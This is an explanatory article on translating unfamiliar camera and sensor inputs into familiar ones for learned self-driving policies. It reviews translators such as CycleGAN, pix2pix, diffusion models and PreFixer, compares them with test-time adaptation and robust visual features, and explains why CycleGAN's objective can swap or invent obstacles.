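# Translating unfamiliar sensor inputs into familiar ones in self-driving cars, and what happens when no counterpart exists

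## Turning an unfamiliar input into a familiar one

Software that learns to drive from recordings does well in scenes like the recorded ones and behaves less predictably elsewhere. One proposed remedy is input translation, in which a separate model, the translator, replaces an unfamiliar camera image with a familiar one that calls for the same action, and the driving software acts on the replacement. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learned on city streets and now faces a country road. If a program could draw a city street with a similar layout that bends the same way, the car would already have a good response to the drawing, and the same steering would work on the country road.

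In McAllister and colleagues' other example, a car takes a foreign stop sign to mean go and probably crashes. Here too the car has replaced something unfamiliar with something familiar, but it relied on a single best guess, which was wrong. They also warned that some inputs may have no meaningful familiar counterpart. That is a separate problem, because the foreign sign does have a counterpart, the stop sign used in the car's home country.

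Both examples are hypothetical. The experiments used a simulated robot car and a remote-control car driving indoors, without traffic signs. By 2018, robotics researchers were already using image translators to redraw images, mostly to move robots from simulation into the real world. McAllister and colleagues' contribution was to treat the right counterpart as uncertain and sample many candidates instead of one.

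### What a driving policy learns

The driving policy is the part of the software that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and speed. Older designs split this work among separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. End-to-end designs train one connected system to go from sensor input to driving action. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to two early neural networks, ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2.

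The simplest way to train such a policy is to have it imitate human drivers. Engineers record what the sensors registered at each moment and what the driver did. The network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's output is close to the driver's actions. Nobody has to write a rule telling the car to brake at red octagons. If the car brakes at one, it is because red octagons and braking occurred together in the recordings.

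Learned policies of this general type now drive commercial cars. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows a single large model that takes in camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data and outputs driving actions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes that model as trained end to end, like Tesla's and Wayve's. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts the company's design with both "pure end-to-end" and modular ones.

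The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the recordings came, and how often each input occurs. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example of driving outside it. The policy learned on urban streets, intersections and roundabouts, from an overhead map image in which pixel values encode speed. It was then tested on roads with speeds of up to 90 km/h. Those speeds produced pixel values that never occurred in training, and the car needed longer to brake. The map reached only 96 metres ahead, which a car at 90 km/h covers in under four seconds.

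How often a situation appears in the training data matters, as well as the range of situations covered. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time, so a huge archive of ordinary driving may hold very few of them. An input is therefore out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution rarely or never contains inputs of its kind. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of the term. McAllister and colleagues used a strict one, in which the old and new distributions barely overlap.

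*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how much unfamiliarity hurts driving performance. It compares pairs of routes in the CARLA driving simulator that have the same location and traffic, except that one route contains something new. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. Other reported effects are larger. For example, *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* cites a 26-fold rise in collisions on generated videos of cut-ins and sudden lane changes. But those scenes are also harder, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

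### Why more of the same data is no cure

One natural response is to make the policy aware of its own ignorance. Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights *w*. A Bayesian method keeps every set that fits the training data *D*, gives each a probability (the posterior over weights), and averages their predictions *y* for an input *x*:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

When different plausible weights give different predictions, the result is uncertain, and the car could slow down. An ensemble, several models trained separately for the same task, approximates this with relatively little computation. The hope is that the models' predictions will differ when an image is unfamiliar.

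McAllister and colleagues argued that it often will not, however large the data set and however accurate the posterior. Training data constrain a model's behaviour only on inputs similar to those data. A vision system trained in the city may make overconfident, wrong or erratic predictions on a country road, and training it on another million city images would not fix this.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mechanism with a standard collection of handwritten digits. The corner pixels in these images are always black, which the computer stores as zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and since zero times any weight is zero, the digits provide no information about what the corner weights should be. A Bayesian method leaves those weights at random values drawn from its starting assumptions, so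 if a corner pixel is bright at test time, the random values affect the answer. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corner. The paper reports that on heavily pixelated photographs, a near-exact Bayesian network scored 44% against 69% for ordinary training, although it had done better on clean ones.

The ordinary network does better there partly by luck. Ignoring an input that was never active in training is the right default when the input is noise in a corner, but a poor one when it is a new kind of obstacle, and the network can't learn the difference from its training data.

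More training data can even make a Bayesian model less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. As examples accumulate, the posterior narrows and plausible weights give increasingly similar predictions, even on those inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Bayesian classifier on airplanes, dogs and trucks and found that it became worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones as the training set grew. They note that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with confidence because it learned only what separates cats from dogs. Approximate uncertainty methods still have some value. Ensembles performed better than the near-exact Bayesian networks on most of Izmailov and colleagues' corrupted images, and McAllister and colleagues kept an approximate method inside their own system, though they did not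 trust it with raw unfamiliar images.

More varied data can help a model handle scenarios missing from its training. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, collected about 4 million real driving demonstrations and withheld two scenario types from training: edging round an obstacle on a highway, and queuing to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did worse on the withheld types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap had nearly closed, and the model did better on the withheld highway manoeuvre than on the similar trained types. It had learned high-speed driving and low-speed edging separately and could combine them. However, both skills were in the training data, and the test measured distance from the human driver's path, with the model never in control of the car. When Zheng and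 colleagues let their models drive in reconstructed scenes, gains in safety slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Targeted additions worked better, but they require someone to know which scenarios are missing. Roughly quadrupling the examples of two rare scenario types, with the total held constant, cut the path error by about a quarter on one and a third on the other.

McAllister and colleagues give two reasons for translating unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones. First, the standard fix is to retrain with data from the new setting, which by definition nobody has in advance. Second, a car that learns on the spot may have to crash to find out which new things cause crashes.

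Both problems have partial solutions. A company entering a new country can run trial drives first, a point Sinha and colleagues make about a delivery drone, so advance data could cover a foreign sign. Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator that generates "what if" events without putting anyone at risk. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets a car ask an expert driver for help when its uncertainty is too high and learn from the answer. Trial drives cover only what somebody foresaw, simulation is limited by the simulator's training, and asking for help works only if the car's uncertainty rises in time.

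Translation changes the policy's input and leaves the policy unchanged. It needs no data from the new setting in advance, but it assumes that the unfamiliar scene and some familiar one share the same underlying facts, such as where the road runs and where the obstacles are.

### When a replacement is good enough

McAllister and colleagues stated their condition informally. The familiar image should be similar enough in meaning that the correct action is equivalent. To make this precise, write x* for the real, unfamiliar input, x for the familiar input put in its place (its *analogue*), and π(x) for the action the driving policy takes on x. Then:

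**x is a usable analogue of x\* if the action π(x) would be acceptable in the real scene x\*.**

The definition concerns the action the policy takes, which may not be the right one. If a policy handles some type of city junction badly, redrawing a country junction as that type is not usable, however faithful the redrawing. An action can also be acceptable without being correct. A car that slows down because it treats a drifting plastic bag as a small animal is driving a little too cautiously, but this does no harm unless a lorry is close behind.

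The familiar input must lead to the right speed as well as the right steering. If a country road is translated into a city street of the right shape, the car will steer correctly but drive at a city speed, which may not suit the traffic behind it or the surface ahead. The 2018 example covers only steering, and the simulated tests used a fixed speed, so they did not examine this problem.

The car cannot check whether a translation meets this definition while driving, because that requires the right response to x*, which it lacks. Engineers can check afterwards, or in a simulator where they know what is really on the road. The definition is still useful because it gives translation the right target, when it is easy to aim for visual likeness instead.

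The familiar image does not have to look like the unfamiliar one. McAllister and colleagues imagine a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. The black ceiling changes a large part of every image but does not affect the risk of collision, so a picture of the same corridor with a white ceiling is a usable analogue.

Likeness is not sufficient either. If a small, unfamiliar obstacle stands some way down that corridor, a picture of the empty corridor still matches the real image almost everywhere, but a robot that acts on it may hit the obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models with a wall across the road, which in most versions carried a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. In one case, SimLingo, which relies on one front camera, planned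 its path along the printed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph.

The picture cannot explain all of that collapse. One version of the wall showed plain brick, and PlanT 2.0, which also scored zero, receives object positions directly from the simulator and no images. Some of these models had not learned to stop for a blocked road. But SimLingo's path along the photograph clearly shows how a scene can look familiar yet require a different action.

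### Three sorts of unfamiliar input

With the definition in hand, unfamiliar inputs fall into groups according to what kind of analogue they have.

In an **appearance shift**, a change in light, weather, colour or camera alters how the scene looks but not the right action. The black ceiling is one example. Another is Sinha and colleagues' drone, which trains on daytime images and flies at night. Usable analogues are plentiful, and a translator mainly has to change the look of the scene while keeping its layout. Sometimes the policy needs no translator. When Gerstenecker and colleagues put altered textures on stop signs, three of four models still stopped. Falling snow is an appearance shift if it only whitens the picture, but not if it also lengthens the braking distance, because that changes the right action.

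Other inputs contain **a new thing that works like a known one**. Statisticians would call this a semantic shift, meaning that the input comes from a category absent in training. Li and colleagues remark that a classifier cannot label such an input correctly, but a driver seldom needs the label. A crocodile crossing the road calls for much the same braking as a pedestrian, so a pedestrian is a usable analogue. Finding the analogue is the difficult part. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' animal tests, two of the models were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs look vaguely human, than to pigs and crocodiles. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) describes a robot that searches by function instead of looks, ranking familiar observations with the help of an expert's description of what corresponds to what. The foreign stop sign also belongs in this group because it has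 a usable analogue, though the car in the story chose a different one.

That leaves **things for which no familiar scene yields an acceptable action**. They are probably rarer than they seem, because most policies have learned to stop for something, and stopping is often acceptable. When a road is blocked from edge to edge, for example, a picture of a stationary queue would probably make the car wait, which is all it needs to do. A harder case is an officer waving cars backwards out of a burning tunnel when the policy's training recordings contain no reversing. Whatever familiar picture the translator supplies, the car will drive forward or stand still, and neither is acceptable. If engineers add reversing to the training data, the same tunnel may have a usable counterpart.

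## Image translators placed in front of the driving software

The simplest translator is a network G that turns each unfamiliar image x\* into one familiar analogue, and the driving policy π then takes the action π(G(x\*)). Engineers can put G in front of a finished driving system.

Many robotics researchers who used translators to move robots out of simulators tried to make simulated images look real before training. VR-Goggles, which Jingwei Zhang and colleagues presented in 2018, instead redrew the real camera's images in the simulator's style while the robot was moving, so that a policy trained only on simulated images could still use them. An extra training term kept successive frames consistent, because translating each frame separately can make the picture flicker. Also in 2018, researchers at the driving company Wayve trained translators between simulated and real road images with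 a shared latent space, a compact internal description to which both kinds of image map. Their policy steered from this description and did not need the translated image. It followed lanes in a real car, although all its steering examples came from simulation.

### How the translators learn

pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues published in 2017, learns from pairs of images that show the same scene in both versions, for example foggy and clear. One part of its training compares each redrawn image with the true clear one and penalises the average difference between their pixels. On its own this produces blur. When the fog leaves several sharp pictures possible, a smeared compromise between them has the smallest expected error. A second network, the discriminator D, counteracts the blur. D learns to tell real clear images from redrawn ones, while G learns to produce images that D gets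 wrong. Two networks that train against each other like this form a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

Paired images are hard to collect on real roads because no camera can record the same traffic in fog and in sunshine at once. Engineers can get them from a simulator or from software that adds fog to clear photographs.

CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues published in the same year, does without pairs. It needs one collection of unfamiliar images and one of familiar images, and the two can show different streets on different days. Its adversarial loss is

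L_adv(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x\*)))]

where x is a familiar image from the collection, D(x) is the probability that D assigns to an image being a real familiar one, and E is an average over the collection. D trains to make this number large and G trains to make it small, which pushes G's output towards pictures that could have come from the familiar collection.

That alone would let G answer every foggy image with the same convincing picture of a sunny street. CycleGAN therefore trains a second translator, F, which turns familiar images into unfamiliar ones, and adds a cycle-consistency loss:

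L_cyc(G, F) = E‖F(G(x\*)) − x\*‖₁ + E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. An image that goes through both translators should come out unchanged, which is possible only if the intermediate image still contains the information about the original scene. Training minimises the adversarial losses for both directions plus a multiple of the cycle loss.

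Neither loss measures whether the translated image leads to the right driving action. Suppose G clears the fog but also flips the image left to right, and F flips it back when it restores the fog. The round trip recovers the original image exactly, and if left and right bends are equally common in the collection, the flipped images look just as real, yet the car would steer the wrong way at every bend. Many versions of CycleGAN add an identity term that penalises G for altering an image that is already familiar. This makes such solutions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

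Both GAN methods also require examples of the unfamiliar condition. This weakens one of the main arguments for translation, that it needs no data from the new setting in advance. If a GAN trained on fog and darkness is given images of snow, the translator itself is working outside its training distribution.

Diffusion models avoid this requirement, because they can learn from familiar images alone. To train one, engineers add random noise to familiar images and teach a network to remove it a little at a time. To translate an unfamiliar image, they add noise to that as well:

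x_t = √ᾱ_t · x\* + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows, so later steps contain less of the picture and more noise. The network then removes the noise step by step, filling in familiar detail because it has learned only what familiar images look like. The chosen t must be large enough for the noise to obscure the fog but small enough to preserve the layout of the road. Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which Jin Gao and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this by guiding each denoising step to keep the coarse structure of the result close to that of the original. They tested it on image classifiers, not on cars.

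The drawback of diffusion for driving is delay. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) ruled it out because its inference times are unrealistic for real-time use, though they give no figure. The delay depends mainly on the number of steps, since the denoising network runs once for each. If one pass took 7 milliseconds, fifty steps would take 350 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres, and a camera recording 15 images a second produces five more. Using fewer steps shortens the delay but usually reduces image quality.

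### A test on a simulated race track

Sobolewski and colleagues compared pix2pix and CycleGAN in a simulator for DonkeyCar, a small self-driving race car. Their driving policy was a network trained on clean images to follow the centre line of the track. They degraded the camera images with darkness, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), rain, fog and snow. They measured the root mean square cross-track error, which is the car's distance from the centre line, in metres.

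They also added a loss that compares control outputs:

L_control = E|π(x) − π(G(x\*))|

Here x is the clean version of the corrupted image x\*. The policy processes both the clean image and the repaired one, and training penalises any difference between the two resulting commands. This training target is close to the definition of a usable analogue, because the repaired image is usable if it leads to the same action as the clean image and that action was acceptable. However, this method requires paired images, which CycleGAN normally does not need.

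In the first version of the experiment, the translators were trained on clean images, darkness, salt-and-pepper noise and rain, but fog and snow appeared only in the test.

| Cross-track error (m) | Clean | Dark | Salt and pepper | Rain | Fog (new) | Snow (new) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.545 | 3.062 | 1.571 | 2.257 | 1.135 | 2.118 | 2.045 |
| Policy retrained on the three known corruptions | 1.410 | 1.627 | 1.469 | 1.520 | 2.338 | 2.250 | 1.810 |
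| CycleGAN, unpaired | 1.611 | 1.499 | 2.559 | 1.424 | 1.178 | 1.965 | 1.764 |
| CycleGAN with control loss | 1.242 | 1.353 | 1.345 | 1.392 | 1.087 | 1.833 | 1.394 |
| pix2pix | 1.648 | 1.403 | 1.552 | 1.451 | 1.415 | 2.003 | 1.605 |
| pix2pix with control loss | 1.984 | 1.950 | 1.966 | 1.922 | 1.602 | 2.028 | 1.951 |

CycleGAN with the control loss had the lowest overall error, 1.394 m against 1.764 m for the unpaired CycleGAN. More than half of that gap comes from salt-and-pepper noise. The unpaired CycleGAN had trained on this noise, but the car still drove worse with its repairs than with no repair. Excluding salt-and-pepper noise, the averages would be about 1.40 m and 1.56 m.

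Fog and snow are the more relevant test, because a translator is meant to cope with conditions nobody prepared for. CycleGAN with the control loss reduced the car's average error on those two conditions modestly, from 1.70 m without repair to 1.51 m. (The paper gives a larger "unseen" figure for the unrepaired car, 2.131 m, but that number matches the average over all five corruptions, none of which the original policy had trained on.) Nearly all of the improvement came from snow. In fog, the unrepaired car already kept closer to the centre line than it did on clean images.

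Retraining the policy was riskier than translating its input. The retrained policy handled the three known corruptions well, but its error in fog was about twice the original policy's.

Sobolewski and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws it from them. Like a diffusion model, it can learn from clean images alone. It helped in rain, but in the dark the car strayed about as far with the VAE (3.147 m) as without it (3.062 m).

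The case for the control loss is weaker than it appears in the table. In a second version of the experiment, the translators were trained on fog and tested on rain, which was new to them. The loss cut CycleGAN's overall error only slightly, from 1.597 m to 1.530 m. It cut pix2pix's error from 2.013 m to 1.656 m, though it had increased that error in the first version. Some of these differences may be chance, because the paper reports one figure per condition and no spread across runs.

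The loss also ties a translator to one particular policy. In the second version, a CycleGAN trained with the retrained policy but run in front of the original one produced an overall error of 2.343 m, which is worse than using no translator. A company that regularly updates its driving software would have to retrain the translator each time. The repaired images also contain a fine grain that a person would take for noise. Sobolewski and colleagues attribute the grain to the policy's reliance on fine detail, which the translator learned to supply.

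A translator can also damage images that were fine. In the second version, plain pix2pix raised the error on clean images from 1.545 m to 2.652 m. The translators ran on every frame, and Sobolewski and colleagues propose adding a detector that switches them on only when an image is unfamiliar. The system would then have to recognise unfamiliar images reliably, a problem that translation was supposed to make less pressing.

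### New cameras and missing cameras

A new camera can make images unfamiliar even in ordinary weather. Manufacturers replace sensors to save money or improve what the car can see, and a network that learned from the old camera may steer differently on images from the new one. *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (von Stein, Wang and Elbaum, 2024) lists such changes at Waymo, Tesla and the former self-driving company Argo, including a move from ordinary lenses to fisheye lenses.

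The translator PreFixer turns the new camera's image into the one the old camera would have produced. Paired images are easy to collect here because engineers can mount both cameras on one car. PreFixer is related to the VAE, and it builds each image from entries in a learned dictionary. Its training penalises pixel differences between its output and the old camera's image and, as in the racing study, differences between the steering commands that the two images produce.

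von Stein and colleagues tested PreFixer in the BeamNG driving simulator with a version of the DAVE-2 steering network. They simulated four changes of camera: a fisheye lens, a shallower depth of focus, a higher resolution and a lower one. The car drove ten unfamiliar 100-metre stretches of road, 25 times each. With the original camera it could complete all of them. With a new camera and PreFixer, which had trained on 50,000 image pairs, it covered between 87.2 and 93.0 metres on average, depending on the change.

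Hand-built corrections, such as a standard formula for undoing fisheye distortion, came close at 84.4 to 90.0 metres. Fine-tuning the steering network on new images reached 71.8 to 82.5 metres. Retraining it on old images altered by software to resemble the new camera's did much worse, at 37 to 64 metres. PreFixer's advantage over hand-built corrections is small, but it doesn't require anyone to work out a correction for each new camera. It also needs little data. With 5,000 pairs, it still matched or beat the best alternative on three of the four changes, but it lost 24.2 metres on the fisheye lens.

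PreFixer adds about 7 milliseconds per image, or 3 after a standard compression step. That is slower than the steering network, which takes only 1.4 milliseconds, but PreFixer still finishes well before the next frame at 15 images a second. These delays suit a real car much better than those of diffusion models. The driving results are less reassuring. The car could finish every stretch with its old camera, but now it stopped short on some of them.

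A translator can also stand in for a sensor that has failed. Cortinhal and Aksoy (2024), in *Depth- and semantics-aware multi-modal domain translation*, describe TITAN-Next, which generates colour camera images from lidar. It first divides the lidar scan into labelled regions such as road, car and building, then generates the picture from those regions alone. They suggest it as a fail-safe for autonomous vehicles. On a standard collection of labelled driving scenes, TITAN-Next beat its predecessor and other methods by 23.7% on a measure of how well regions overlap with the correct ones. This result is encouraging for the layout of the scene, but the measure does not test driving. Lidar also does not record colour, so the colour of a traffic light in such a picture would not be based on sensor data.

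### Translating footage before the car drives

Translators also work offline, where their mistakes cannot steer a car directly. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo system that converts ordinary dashcam video into the recordings a Waymo vehicle would have made, with eight camera views and a lidar scan. Dashcam owners tend to keep and share footage of unusual events, so these videos contain many of the near misses and crashes that a company's own fleet rarely records. Waymo's software can't use the videos as they are because each comes from a single camera of unknown make, mounted behind another car's windscreen.

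No collection of matching dashcam and Waymo recordings existed, so the team made one. They took about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's own recordings and rebuilt each as a three-dimensional model that changes over time. They used these models to render what a dashcam in the same place would have filmed, varying the lens and the mounting position. The team then trained a diffusion model to convert the artificial dashcam video into the real recording. Diffusion is too slow to use on the road, but the delay doesn't matter here because the conversion happens in a data centre.

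Human raters compared Sensor2Sensor's conversions of real dashcam footage with those of two other methods, and ranked its images first in 83% of cases and its lidar scans first in 68%. In the examples the team shows, perception software trained on real data also gave comparable results on generated scenes. These tests measure realism but do not show whether a policy drives better after training on converted footage. Most of the eight views also cover areas the dashcam never filmed, so the model has to make up what is there.

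Sensor2Sensor converts footage for training instead of translating images while the car is driving. The converted footage widens the training distribution, so fewer inputs fall outside it and need translating. This has a clear safety advantage for rare events, because engineers can inspect converted footage of a crash and discard it if it looks wrong, whereas a car has to act on its translated image within a fraction of a second.

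### Changing the model instead of the input

Translating the input is one of several ways to adjust a system after training. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list it alongside test-time adaptation, which keeps updating a model's weights during use without labelled examples.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, developed a version for driving. It updates on average 0.11% of a model's weights after each frame so as to reduce the loss

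L(θ) = H(θ) + ‖p̂(θ) − p‖²

where θ stands for the adjustable weights. H is the average uncertainty in what the model perceives, so reducing it makes the model more decisive. That could simply make the model confidently wrong, which is why the second term is there. It takes the position p̂ that the model, given the previous frame, would have predicted for the car now, and compares it with the car's actual position p. A further check discards any update that fails to reduce this second term.

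Fang and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. With strong random noise on the camera images, paths planned by UniAD, a well-known end-to-end driving model, had a collision rate of 0.95%. Adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. The rate on clean images was 0.29%, so adaptation removed about a third of the increase caused by the noise. In snow, the rate fell from 0.97% to 0.84%. Fog barely affected UniAD even without adaptation (0.32%), and adaptation made almost no difference (0.31%). The updates took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame across six driving models, and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. Unlike pix2pix, adaptation did not worsen results on clean images.

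The recorded drives, however, make the task easier than it would be on the road. The position p in the loss comes from a human driver's path, so the model keeps getting hints about what a good driver did. A car that drives itself follows its own plan, so its position will tend to agree with that plan even when the plan is bad. In NAVSIM, a test in which each model gets only one update before a simulator plays out its planned path, adaptation recovered 9.3% of the lost score on average. Fang and colleagues also show a single simulated drive with UniAD in control, in which the unadapted car collides with a vehicle cutting in and the adapted one finishes the route.

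Adapting the model, unlike redrawing its input, can help with changes other than appearance. Fang and colleagues trained another model, SparseDrive, only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where the streets are different and traffic keeps to the left. A translator could make Singapore look like Boston, but the traffic would still be on the left. With adaptation, the collision rate in one district fell from 0.45% to 0.25%. The gains in the other two were smaller in absolute terms, and all three rates stayed well above the model's 0.01% in Boston.

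For changes of appearance, building the policy on better visual features may make both remedies unnecessary. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, created a benchmark called navdream to measure how much appearance alone matters. They took 2,304 recorded driving scenes and used an image generator to redraw each in ten styles, including heavy snow, sunset, motion blur and the toy-like look of a driving simulator. They kept the road layout the same and judged the planners against the human driver's original path. The benchmark translates familiar images into unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the usual direction, and it is reliable only to the extent that the generator leaves the road and traffic where they were.

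The scores of three driving planners fell by 5.8% to 10.1% on redrawn styles that none of the models had trained on. Training on five other redrawn styles reduced the drop to between 3.1% and 5.3%. The most effective change was to replace the part of each planner that processes images with DINOv3, a large vision model already trained on a vast and varied set of images, and to keep its weights fixed while the rest of the planner learned to drive. The drop then shrank to between 0.7% and 1.0%, even though these planners had not trained on any redrawn images. Keeping the weights fixed was important, since with a smaller DINOv3 model the score fell by 2.2% when the weights were fixed and by 7.5% when training on driving data could change them.

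No study has compared these approaches on the same roads, and the scores from different studies are not comparable. Still, the navdream result makes run-time translators harder to justify, because a planner that loses 1% of its score in snow has little to gain from a translator that adds delay and may alter the scene. The racing and PreFixer policies were small networks trained on a narrow range of images, and translators can help such networks most. A translator remains a reasonable choice when a company can't retrain its policy, or when a new lens distorts the image in ways that general-purpose features are not robust to.

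### Which unfamiliar inputs the tests covered

The driving tests of translators provide evidence only about appearance shifts. Even the snow in the racing study only whitened the camera image and did not change the track's grip. None of the tests included a new kind of obstacle, an unknown sign, or a scene that would lead to a bad action no matter which familiar image it was translated into.

The training methods partly explain this. The control loss needs a familiar counterpart for every unfamiliar image, which exists only if the same scene could have looked familiar. A foggy road has a clear-weather counterpart, but a road with a crocodile on it has none. Somebody would first have to decide that a pedestrian is the right substitute for the crocodile, and none of the losses above encodes that decision. CycleGAN and diffusion can work without paired images, but they favour output that looks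 like the training images. An empty road also fits that description, so they could remove the crocodile instead of replacing it.

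## How a translated image can lose or invent what matters

As the left-right flip showed, a translator can satisfy both of CycleGAN's losses perfectly and still change what is on the road. It may also erase or add objects because they are more common in one image collection than in the other. A model that has learned only familiar images may replace anything it cannot represent with familiar content.

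### Many translators fit the same images

Suppose half of the foggy training images show an obstacle on the road, and so do half of the clear ones. The correct translator removes the fog and leaves the obstacles alone. Another translator removes the fog, deletes every obstacle and adds one to every empty road. Half of its images still show an obstacle, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them from real ones. The reverse translator restores the fog and reverses the obstacle changes, so translating an image there and back returns the original. A car using this translator would brake on empty roads and drive into obstacles.

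Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this is a general weakness of CycleGAN's objective. Let φ be any reversible reshuffling of the unfamiliar images that leaves their overall distribution unchanged, such as the exchange of obstacles and empty roads. If the translators G and F achieve a perfect score, then so do

G′(x\*) = G(φ(x\*)) and F′(x) = φ⁻¹(F(x))

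G′ reshuffles the images before it translates them. Since the reshuffling does not affect the distribution, the output of G′ matches the familiar collection exactly as well as the output of G. The round trip works too:

F′(G′(x\*)) = φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x\*)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x\*)) = x\*

Conversely, exactly one reshuffling connects any two perfect pairs of translators, so there are as many perfect solutions as reshufflings. They all have the same loss, so the loss can't identify the right one.

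The problem doesn't depend on an even split between obstacles and empty roads. If 1% of the scenes contain an obstacle, a reshuffling can exchange them with any other 1%, such as empty roads beside a wall. Such an abrupt exchange might be hard for a neural network to learn, but smooth reshufflings also exist. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that there is a continuous one under mild conditions. Their simplest example is a bell curve with mean μ, which stays the same when every value s changes to 2μ − s. In driving, s could be an obstacle's sideways distance from the middle of the lane. If μ is zero, a translator could show an obstacle one metre to the left as one metre to the right, and a car that swerved left to avoid it would hit the real one.

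The ambiguity affects any method that learns only by matching the two distributions, whether or not it uses a GAN. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten 7 that becomes a printed 3 even though the two distributions match perfectly.

Networks sometimes learn these wrong solutions. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection, so the natural solution was to leave every image unchanged. Using a separate classifier to identify the digits in the output, they found that the CycleGAN had learned to permute them, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

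That network squeezed each image through a narrow bottleneck, with no direct connections from input to output. Many translators for street scenes preserve the spatial layout through most of their layers, which makes copying a scene easier than rearranging it. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that a network's structure strongly affects how often such errors occur, since the loss does nothing to prevent them. This influence probably explains why CycleGAN often works, but it is only a tendency and doesn't guarantee that the network will translate a particular obstacle correctly.

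The identity term, which discourages changes to familiar images, helps only partly. Moriakov and colleagues translated brain scans from one type of MRI image to another and measured whether the loss could distinguish the translations from their mirror images. Without the identity term, the loss was 0.83 for the translations and 1.01 for the mirror images. That difference is small given how much less accurate the mirror images were. In one direction of translation, they scored 15.4 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the true scan, where higher is better, while the translations scored 23.8. A moderate identity term widened the gap in the loss to 0.46 against 2.31. But it improved the translations by less than a decibel, and doubling its weight erased most of that gain.

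The term also makes sense only if the two kinds of image are similar. When they differ greatly, engineers have to give it a small weight, and much of the ambiguity returns. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

### Conditions that make the mapping unique

Shrestha and Fu's solution is to match the images in groups. Training compares foggy city streets with clear city streets and foggy motorways with clear motorways, using the same translator for every group. In the bell-curve example, suppose the mean obstacle position is different in the city and on motorways. Reflecting positions about the city's mean leaves the city's curve unchanged but moves the motorway's curve, so the discriminator for motorways can detect the error.

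The proof that this recovers the correct translation rests on three conditions. Every unfamiliar image must have exactly one familiar counterpart, and the reverse. Both collections need labels for some property that translation should preserve. Finally, the groups must differ enough that, for any two separate regions of the space of images, at least one group gives the regions different probabilities. If ρ is an upper limit on the chance that a given pair of groups fails this last condition, training with I groups has a correct optimum with probability of at least

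1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2)

When ρ is one half, the formula gives 50% for two groups and 98.4% for four groups, which form six pairs. The formula in effect treats the pairs as independent, which may well not hold for groups of road scenes.

Shrestha and Fu tested the method on images whose correct translations they knew, and measured the perceived difference between each result and the correct image, where zero means identical. When the translator had to rotate digits by 90 degrees, with images grouped by digit, the difference was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for CycleGAN. When it had to turn sketches of shoes into rotated photographs, with images grouped into four types of shoe, the difference was 0.29, compared with 0.65 for CycleGAN. Another method that used the same group labels scored 0.38, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement.

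The digit results also show that realistic-looking translations can be wrong. A competing translator, U-GAT-IT, scored better than Shrestha and Fu's method on a standard measure of how closely a set of pictures resembles the target collection, but its individual translations were more than twice as far from the correct ones. Because the measure compares whole collections, it cannot detect when contents have been swapped if the collection still looks the same.

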